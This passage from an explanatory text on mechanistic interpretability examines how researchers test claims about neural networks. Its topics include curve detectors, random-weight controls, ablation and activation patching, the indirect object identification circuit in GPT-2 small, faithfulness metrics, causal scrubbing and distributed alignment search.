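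Some of these tests would probably have passed or failed together. The team displayed the attribution results using feature visualisation, so if that procedure tends to produce curved shapes, both tests would look stronger than they are. Rotated photographs and drawn curves both measure sensitivity to orientation. But the drawn-curve test could have failed when the photograph test passed, because a neuron that actually detects clocks should respond much less to a bare arc. The angle test could have failed even if all the others had passed, because a neuron that responds to any edge at the right orientation would also respond to curves. The hand labels could have shown that the neuron also responds moderately to something else, which feature visualisation would miss because it searches only for the maximum activation.

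In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds its curve detectors, then tested their account by setting the weights of a small artificial network by hand to follow the same method. Its neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the original detectors, across a range of sizes and orientations. The test could have failed even if every result in the table had been right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is not enough to build one. The match shows that the proposed method can produce curve detection, although a different method might produce similar responses.

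The case has weak points, most of which the team pointed out. Neuron 3b:379 fires on 11% of image positions, mostly weakly, and many of the weakly activating photographs contained no curve that the labeller could see. When the team weighted activations by their size, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because attribution revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. They may well be right, but this uses one test to excuse the result of another, and a second labeller would have been a better check. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also change the activation by several standard deviations, and nobody knows why small lines perpendicular to the curve increase the neurons' activation.

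The ten neurons also left gaps in the range of orientations. Some neurons that respond to two orientations at once help fill them. If the network represents curves at every orientation, it should have more detectors, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports finding additional ones with sparse autoencoders.

The team expected the project to take a week, but it took months. They still think a quick look is usually enough to get the main function of a group of neurons right, and point out that their first impression of the curve detectors was correct. This seems too optimistic, since a first impression of neuron 221 would have been wrong. The team also chose curves partly because they are a modest step from the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted, so their first impression was already likely to be right.

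### In defence of looking

Qualitative evidence also counts. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, March 2024) argues that qualitative results may be more central to interpretability than to other fields. Young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that took many decades to lead to measurements such as white blood cell counts in cancer research. Chemists' spectral lines became properly quantitative only when Niels Bohr realised what they revealed about electron orbitals.

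Qualitative observation matters because a researcher has to notice something before she can decide what to count. OpenAI's quantitative score for neuron labels failed to catch labels that were half wrong, while the BERT team discovered their interpretability illusion by reading three short lists of sentences. A qualitative observation can also have a very high likelihood ratio. If ten neurons each respond to the same shape at a different angle, hardly any rival explanation would have predicted it, and researchers don't need a significance test to see that.

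Careful observation found something real in the cases of cells and spectral lines, but it also led astronomers in the late nineteenth century to draw networks of canals on Mars that did not exist. Cells were accepted because other people could see them in other tissue through other microscopes. Researchers can check a neuron's label in a similar way by testing the neuron on a new dataset or a set of artificial inputs, which often takes an afternoon.

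### The same method on an untrained network

Another check is to compare the results with those from a null model, in which the claimed mechanism is absent. An obvious choice is a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so if it yields the same evidence, that evidence can't show that the trained network learned the mechanism.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to saliency maps for image classifiers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts their finding that the maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are replaced with random ones. So a map that highlights the dog in a photograph is poor evidence that the classifier learned to recognise dogs. A map that changes when the weights change passes a minimum test, though it may still be wrong.

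Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model then labelled a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, they marked some tokens in each of several texts and asked the language model to identify the texts where the marks matched the feature's activations.

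For the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores. The random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained one. As a control, the team also replaced every token's embedding in the trained models with fresh random noise, so that a repeated token got a different embedding each time. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score.

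The control suggests why random networks do so well. In an ordinary random network, each token still has one fixed embedding, and random layers don't erase the differences between tokens. Suppose that an activation *x* is a mixture of a few features, so that *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists how strongly each feature is present and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

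*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The list *z* is the same even though the directions have changed, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations look more like sparse mixtures, and they leave open which effect matters more.

On this account, many of the labels for the random networks are correct. If a feature fires on a single word, a label naming that word is accurate and scores highly, but the score does not show that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features there were more abstract, while in random models features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. They say explicitly that some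 features of trained models reflect learned computation, and that their result concerns what the average scores can establish. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, about one in 20 will pass by chance.

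*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested a BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. The test deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and according to the paper, these correlations should disappear with it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss, because the random network had no concept of sentiment but its activations still carried information about the words, which the probe could learn from. So a successful probe on a trained network shows that information about sentiment is available, which is a weaker claim than that the network computes or uses sentiment.

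The remedy proposed there is to run every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well and report how much better the trained network does. For probes, this removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained version of the network to learn more about where and when a feature appeared.

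Checking that an explanation fits a trained network better than a random one is still a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations may pass it equally well. For example, the label "song titles" for neuron 221 might fit nothing in an untrained BERT, but it would still fail to describe what the neuron responds to in Wikipedia text.

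## Evidence from ablation and patching

A neuron's label, such as "song titles", can be correct even if no later part of the network uses the neuron. To find out whether a part contributes to a behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. Ablation removes the part's contribution, while activation patching replaces its activation with one from a run on another input.

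### What replaces the activation

An ablated part still has to output something, because the network adds its output to the residual stream. Researchers usually choose one of three replacements:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* uses the part's average activation over a reference set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses the activation that the part had on one other input.

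Setting a part's output to zero may give it a value it never has in normal use. Suppose one number in a head's output stays close to 10 on every input, and later layers work properly only when that number is near 10. Setting it to zero then disrupts the model, even though the number carried no information about the input. A researcher who saw the right answer disappear could wrongly conclude that the head computes that answer.

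Mean and resample ablation reduce this problem by keeping activations closer to their usual values, but they also remove less information. If every sentence in the reference set stops just before a name, the average activation still carries the information that a name comes next. Ablation then removes only information that varies between the sentences, such as which name it is.

### Three runs of the network

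Consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". Activation patching takes three runs:

1. In the *clean run*, the researcher runs the model on this sentence and stores every activation. She also records the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
2. In the *counterfactual run*, she uses a similar sentence without the clue to the answer, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and stores those activations too.
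3. In the *patched run*, she runs the model on one of the two sentences again, but overwrites one part's activation with the stored value from the other. The model computes everything after that part as usual, and she measures the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" again.

A researcher can patch in either direction. To test whether an attention head is necessary for the answer, she runs the clean sentence but replaces that head's activation with the one from the counterfactual sentence. She can also run the counterfactual sentence and restore the head's clean activation, which tests whether that is sufficient to bring the answer back.

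The two tests can disagree. Suppose that two heads work side by side:

| Arrangement | Corrupt one head in the clean sentence | Restore one head in the counterfactual sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | "Mary" survives | "Mary" returns |
| The model needs both heads | "Mary" disappears | "Mary" doesn't return |

Corrupting heads one at a time will miss both heads in the first arrangement, and restoring them one at a time will miss both in the second. Even when the tests agree, they show only where the computation happens, not which algorithm the network uses.

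### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit found this way completes the sentence about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The team made test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

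They proposed that the model finds all the names so far, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit assigns this algorithm to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
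| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and also signal the first one's position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
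| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers stop working |

The team worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, a version of activation patching that changes only what one head sends to a chosen later part of the model. The other heads keep their clean activations, so the measurement excludes any influence that passes through them. The team first identified the name movers, which had the largest direct effect on the correct answer. They then found the S-inhibition heads, which most affected the name movers' queries, and finally the heads that supplied the S-inhibition heads with information.

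Other experiments tested what the heads do. The team took the network's representation of a name and calculated what a name mover would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team also ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar. The two previous-token heads still attended to the preceding token more than any other head in the model did, so their proposed function was not limited to the 15 templates.

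The most informative experiment tested the signal from the S-inhibition heads. According to the explanation, this signal has two components, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. The team patched in outputs from altered sentences in which the position, the name, or both pointed to the wrong person.

| Message from the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference, correct name minus the other |
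|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 |
| Name reversed | 1.77 |
| Position reversed | −0.99 |
| Both reversed | −3.16 |

With both reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". This is much better evidence than an ablation would provide. If the heads only supported the task in some general way, disrupting them should weaken the preference for "Mary", but we would have little reason to expect a similarly strong preference for "John".

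The explanation also has gaps. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of the circuit and never ablated them when scoring it. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. So the circuit depends on MLP computation that the explanation doesn't cover. They also say they skipped some checks of the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. The induction heads have an unusual role here, since they normally help predict the next token by copying.

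### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit as a whole. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference after mean ablation of every head outside a chosen set. They computed the ablation means from sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the repeated name.

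**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 3.10 of the model's 3.56, or 87%.

**Completeness** requires the circuit to leave out nothing that contributes. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, and either is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. To expose the omission, she can remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then fails, while the model carries on with its second copy. For every subset *K* of the circuit, this difference should therefore be small:

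|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

A circuit of 26 heads has far too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when the team searched for subsets that would give large differences, they found some of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference for the correct name. One subset from the search mixed heads from five classes, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

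**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researcher must find a set *K* of other heads such that, with *K* removed, removing the head as well makes a clear difference. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is easy to pass because the researcher may choose a different *K* for each head. Two of the backup heads changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the team had removed all the name movers and negative heads.

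The team also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers, among other heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is better, even though it leaves out heads with a measurable effect on the output. Errors in a circuit can cancel out. For example, removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's own. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the targeted search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

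A circuit that omits several relevant heads is about as likely to get a high faithfulness score as one that includes them. A high score is still evidence that the circuit isn't missing something essential, such as all four S-inhibition heads. Removing those heads from the circuit cut its logit difference to 0.24.

### A normalised score, and what its average hides

The 87% is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. This gives the circuit credit for any preference that remains after the researcher has ablated everything. Many later papers subtract that remainder from both numbers, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*:

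faithfulness score = (circuit − fully ablated model) ÷ (full model − fully ablated model)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.1 for the circuit, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 3.5 for the full model. The score is (3.1 − 0.5) ÷ (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.6 ÷ 3.0, or about 0.87. Without subtracting the ablated model's 0.5, it would be 3.1 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.89. The difference is small here, but an empty circuit would score 0.14 instead of zero.

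Arora and colleagues measure completeness with the same formula, except that they ablate the circuit and keep everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This measure is much easier to compute than Wang and colleagues' version, but it tests only one removal, so it can miss problems that appear when only part of the circuit is removed.

A good average can also hide bad results on individual inputs. If a circuit scores 1.4 on half the sentences and 0.4 on the other half, its average is 0.9, which looks excellent. With the same full and ablated values as before, its logit difference would be 4.7 on the first half and 1.7 on the second, while the model's would be 3.5 on both. The circuit produces too strong an effect on the first half and less than half the effect on the second, so it does not match the model on any sentence.

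### The score depends on how researchers ablate

Several apparently minor choices can change a faithfulness score a great deal. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate whole parts or single connections;
- which replacement value to use;
- which token positions to ablate;
- whether to corrupt or restore activations;
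- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

They then rescored the IOI circuit using different ablation methods. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only the positions the circuit specifies. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. When they ablated connections only at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. This result is the most worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections and positions, which makes this the closest test of their claim.

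A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.2 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.1 ÷ 2.25, or 93%. Dividing first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit.

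Some of the disagreement arises because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was already known. One connection in it carries only the position of each token. Position doesn't vary between inputs, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes the information and the connection looks essential. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the researcher counts keeping track of position as part of the task.

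Resample ablation can also put misleading information into the model. Another circuit helps a model identify which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, its accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. Resample ablation reduced accuracy to 0%, because every replacement activation came from an athlete who played a different sport.

They recommend that researchers describe their ablation exactly and match it to their claim. Researchers should ablate connections if the circuit consists of connections. They should use zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it is meant to explain only the choice between names. This answers most of the criticism, because a circuit can explain one of these behaviours correctly even if it scores badly on a test of another. But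 researchers can still try several methods and report the one with the best score, unless they commit to a method in advance.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) says that most circuit studies still keep all the outgoing connections of every part in the circuit, not just the ones they claim matter. In the paper's experiments on copying in five language models, keeping them all raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A researcher who claims that head A matters only through head B should cut A's other outgoing connections before testing the claim.

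### Inputs on which the circuit fails

An explanation of a task should hold for unusual examples of the task as well as ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. One was the IOI circuit. The second, the greater-than circuit, is also in GPT-2 small and completes texts such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a small attention-only model and predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

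For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 counterfactual ones, giving a million pairs. They used resample ablation on everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. The divergence is zero if the two assign the same probability to every token, and it grows as their predictions move apart.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
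|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The IOI circuit's average error was almost as high as the greater-than circuit's maximum. The greater-than circuit performed well, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Many of the IOI circuit's worst failures involved a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. If so, the circuit is missing a part that matters only for some sentences, and the omission would barely affect an average over mostly unromantic ones.

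This test is stricter than the original test of the IOI circuit. It uses KL divergence, which compares predictions across the whole vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain the preference for one name over another. It also pairs sentences with different objects and places, while the original ablation kept the template fixed. These differences may account for some of the high average, but they explain the romantic pattern less well because they applied to every other object too.

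As a remedy, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose reporting high percentiles alongside the average. They calculate that about 1,300 independent samples are enough to give a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is an upper limit on the true 95th percentile. Most circuit studies could use that many samples.

Miller and colleagues found that a few sentences gave the IOI circuit scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) partly answer such complaints about individual inputs in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, showing that these extremes usually come from dividing by a number close to zero. If the model's preference shifts by 0.01 between the clean and counterfactual inputs, and the circuit's shifts by 0.05, the score is 500% even though the two shifts differ by only 0.04. They found this pattern across three tasks and two models,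 and consider the variation "largely benign".

Wu and colleagues are probably right about the extreme ratios. But KL divergence doesn't involve dividing by the size of the model's preference, so their argument doesn't explain the IOI circuit's failures on kisses and necklaces. It also doesn't explain Miller and colleagues' finding that the circuit scores consistently higher when John comes before Mary in the sentence than when Mary comes first. Wu and colleagues themselves found that models use different circuits for differently worded versions of a task, and they recommend testing any claim about a task's circuit on several templates.

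### Testing circuits against an ideal

Whether 87% is a good score depends on what researchers compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
- *Independence*: after removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. If the remainder still does better on the sentences the model finds easy, it retains information about the task.
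- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researcher has added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits, including two in compiled transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
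| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits are a useful control because they show that a correct circuit can pass. The IOI circuit's failure on minimality is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered, since a circuit can need all its heads and still contain superfluous connections. They tested heads rather than connections, and they could remove any other parts they chose before testing each head.

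These tests are so strict that a circuit can fail one and still be useful. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every sentence would fail equivalence completely, because it would never score higher than the model. The greater-than circuit failed all three tests but was the most reliable of the three circuits in the search for bad inputs. A flawed circuit can also pass if the researcher uses too few examples to detect the flaw, because the default assumption is that a circuit is ideal until the data show otherwise.

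Shi and colleagues therefore added two more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with a null model of random circuits. Researchers can make these tests harder or easier by choosing which random circuits to use. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits are far from random parts of the network but could be much better. In two of the published circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. For the IOI circuit, this supports the weaker claim that the circuit contains many of the parts that matter, but leaves out some that do or includes some that don't.

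### When other parts compensate

Ablating part of a network sometimes changes how the rest behaves, which violates an assumption of the method. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the correct name, and one of the negative heads had started to contribute positively. The team discovered the eight backup name movers this way.

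When part of a network is ablated, other parts sometimes compensate. One suggested cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. The paper also found that late MLP layers push down the score of the most likely token. If an ablation lowers that score, these layers may push it down less, which would hide part of the damage.

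This self-repair makes a negative result much less informative. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a head matters, and ablating it changes almost nothing. If this result had a 95% chance of occurring with an unimportant head and a 5% chance with an important one, her belief should drop to 5%. But if backups hide the loss of half of all important heads, the chance of seeing this result with an important head is at least 50%, and her belief should drop only to about 34%. Large effects are more reliable evidence in this respect, since compensation usually makes effects look smaller.

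One remedy is to hold the later heads at their clean activations, as path patching does, so that they can't compensate. This measures the head's direct contribution when the model runs normally. Letting the later heads respond measures what would happen if the head were missing. Both measurements can be useful, but they can differ, just as a factory's main generator may supply all its power even though a backup would start if it failed. Another remedy is to ablate groups of heads, as Wang and colleagues did in their tests of completeness, although a large model has too many groups to test them all.

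Researchers still have no general fix for backup behaviour, which Bayat Makou and colleagues count among the well-known complications of finding circuits. They point out that if a computation can take several routes, each connection may look dispensable by itself, so an automated search has to select which to keep. This is one reason repeated searches can return different circuits.

### A shared benchmark

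Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Researchers now often use automated methods, which score every part or connection by its estimated importance and keep the highest-scoring ones. EAP-IG, for example, uses gradients (how quickly the output changes as an activation changes) to approximate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching them one by one.

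Nobody can tell whose method is better if every team chooses its own task, ablation and score. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers compare methods on common terms. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on it, with other gradient-based methods close behind. Arora and colleagues report that RelP, a method they helped develop, outperforms the other methods of this kind. Barez and colleagues also see a need for standardised evaluation and propose a framework with five dimensions for judging mechanistic claims.

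Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects, and their work shows how much practice has changed since 2022. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 different pairs to test it. Using RelP, they found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Testing on new sentences rules out a circuit that merely suits the examples used to find it. But the scores are still averages, measured under mean ablation on sentences built from templates.

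A benchmark removes much of researchers' freedom to choose a method that favours their results, and it can show that one search procedure finds high-scoring circuits more reliably than another, but it doesn't change what the score measures. If a benchmark ranked circuits only by the faithfulness gap that Wang and colleagues measured, the 13-head version of the IOI circuit would rank above the 26-head version, and a method that optimised for that gap would leave out the negative heads.

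## Testing a whole proposed algorithm

A list of 26 heads doesn't specify an algorithm, and a high faithfulness score shows only that those heads are enough to reproduce most of the output. To test an algorithm, a researcher has to predict what the network will do when she changes one of the algorithm's intermediate values. Wang and colleagues did this when they reversed the position signal from the S-inhibition heads, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Causal abstraction is a general method for such experiments.

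### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal relation between a simple algorithm and a network. It holds when changing a value in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations in the network have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses definitions in which the algorithm is a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables determine which others. The researcher also needs a map that translates the network's activations into values of those variables.

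Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The researcher thinks it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. The three inputs, *S* and the output are the high-level variables. She might map *S* to 20 particular neurons in the second layer. Without a map, she can't use her hypothesis to predict the results of experiments inside the network.

She tests it with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a precise prediction attached:

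1. She runs the network on a base input, 2, 3, 4. It outputs 9.
2. She runs it on a source input, 5, 2, 1, and stores the activations of the 20 neurons. If she is right, they now hold *S* = 7.
3. She makes the change in the algorithm, setting *S* to 7 and keeping *c* = 4. The algorithm outputs 11.
4. She runs the network on the base input again, with the stored activations copied in, and checks whether it also outputs 11.

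Rival accounts of the 20 neurons predict other outputs:

| What the 20 neurons hold | Output on 2, 3, 4 | Output after the interchange |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| The final total | 9 | 8 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

All five accounts predict 9 on an ordinary run, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. The interchange separates all five, but this depends on the choice of source. With 5, 2, 7 as the source, the first two accounts would both predict 11.

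Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If a task has only two possible answers, guessing gives about 50%. The strictest definition of causal abstraction requires a match for every value the variables could be set to. In practice, researchers only use values that some input produces, so even 100% accuracy leaves other values untested.

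### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, a researcher changes something that should matter and checks that the output changes as predicted. Another test is to change everything that should *not* matter and check that the output stays the same. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues published a method based on this idea, *Causal Scrubbing*, in 2022. It replaces every activation that the hypothesis allows to be replaced, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

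In the addition example, the 20 neurons should depend only on *a* + *b*. For the input 2, 3, 4, the researcher can replace their activations with those from the input 1, 4, 9, since 1 + 4 is also 5. Parts that have no role in the hypothesis can take their activations from any input. The output should still be 9. If the neurons hold *a* alone, the output will be 1 + 3 + 4 = 8.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards through the hypothesis, making new swaps at each step. A single answer can therefore depend on activations from many different inputs. The usual score is based on the loss, a measure of prediction error:

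share recovered = (loss with random outputs − loss after scrubbing) ÷ (loss with random outputs − original loss)

If the loss is 1.0 for the intact network, 3.0 when researchers shuffle its outputs between inputs, and 1.4 after scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers 1.6 of the 2.0 difference between the intact and shuffled losses, or 80%.

One of the team's test cases was a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They thought it checked whether the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and whether every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second. If this hypothesis was right, swapping activations between strings with the same result on a check should not hurt performance. The network kept most of its performance but not all of it, so the hypothesis described the algorithm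 well but incompletely.

The other case was a two-layer language model with induction heads. If the simple account of matching and copying were complete, swapping in activations from unrelated texts that share the relevant tokens should do little harm, but it removed much of the benefit the heads provide. Revised hypotheses in which the heads use more of the surrounding text recovered considerably more of that benefit. The experiment showed that the simple account is incomplete, although the heads may still match and copy.

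A scrubbing score means little without knowing how much the hypothesis allowed the researcher to swap. A hypothesis that gives every part a role and lets each part depend on every detail of the input permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the performance without explaining anything. Errors can also cancel out, as they did in the 13-head version of the IOI circuit.

### Searching for the right direction

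Both methods require the researcher to say where the network holds a variable. If *S* is spread over hundreds of neurons that also represent other things, no set of neurons will hold *S* alone. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the location from data:

1. It rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, each of which is a mixture of neurons.
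2. It performs interchange interventions on a few of the new coordinates, then rotates the result back.
3. It compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer together.
4. After many repetitions, the researcher measures the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

The network's own weights never change. When the search is for a single direction *v* of length 1, the intervention is

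new activation = base activation + (amount of *v* in source − amount of *v* in base) × *v*

The amount of *v* is the dot product of the activation with *v*. Everything at right angles to *v* keeps its original value.

A standard test for DAS is the hierarchical equality task. The network receives four items and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. The natural algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. Sutter and colleagues repeated the original experiment with a three-layer network. Interventions on individual neurons generally worked worst. Rotations worked better, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stops representing the two equalities in an accessible form.

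DAS rewards any direction that produces the intended output. A direction can do that even if the network never uses it.

### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden numbers. Given an input *x*, the network sets *c* = *x*, *d* = 0 and *e* = *x*, then outputs 2*d* + *e*, which always equals *x*. Although *c* tracks the input, it has no effect on the output. Changing *d* would change the output, but the network always sets it to 0. The input therefore affects the output only through *e*.

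Suppose we now patch from a source run with *x* = 1 into a base run with *x* = −1, along the direction (*c* + *d*)/√2, an equal mixture of *c* and *d*. The component along this direction is 1/√2 in the source and −1/√2 in the base, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, which raises both *c* and *d* by 1. This gives *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, and the output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, as if the input had been 1.

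| What the researcher patches | *c* | *d* | *e* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| *c* alone | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| *d* alone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| *c* and *d*, each in full | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The direction (*c* + *d*)/√2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| *e* alone | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The patch along the mixed direction works by turning variation in *c* into a value of *d* that never occurs in normal use. A researcher who saw only that result would conclude that the network represents *x* along this direction and uses it to produce the output. Patching *c* and *d* in full would show that neither carries the signal.

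The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find where the model represents which of the two names comes first in the IOI task. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. This MLP had made no significant contribution in the original study. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect anything later. For comparison, they searched the residual stream after that layer.

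| What the team patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
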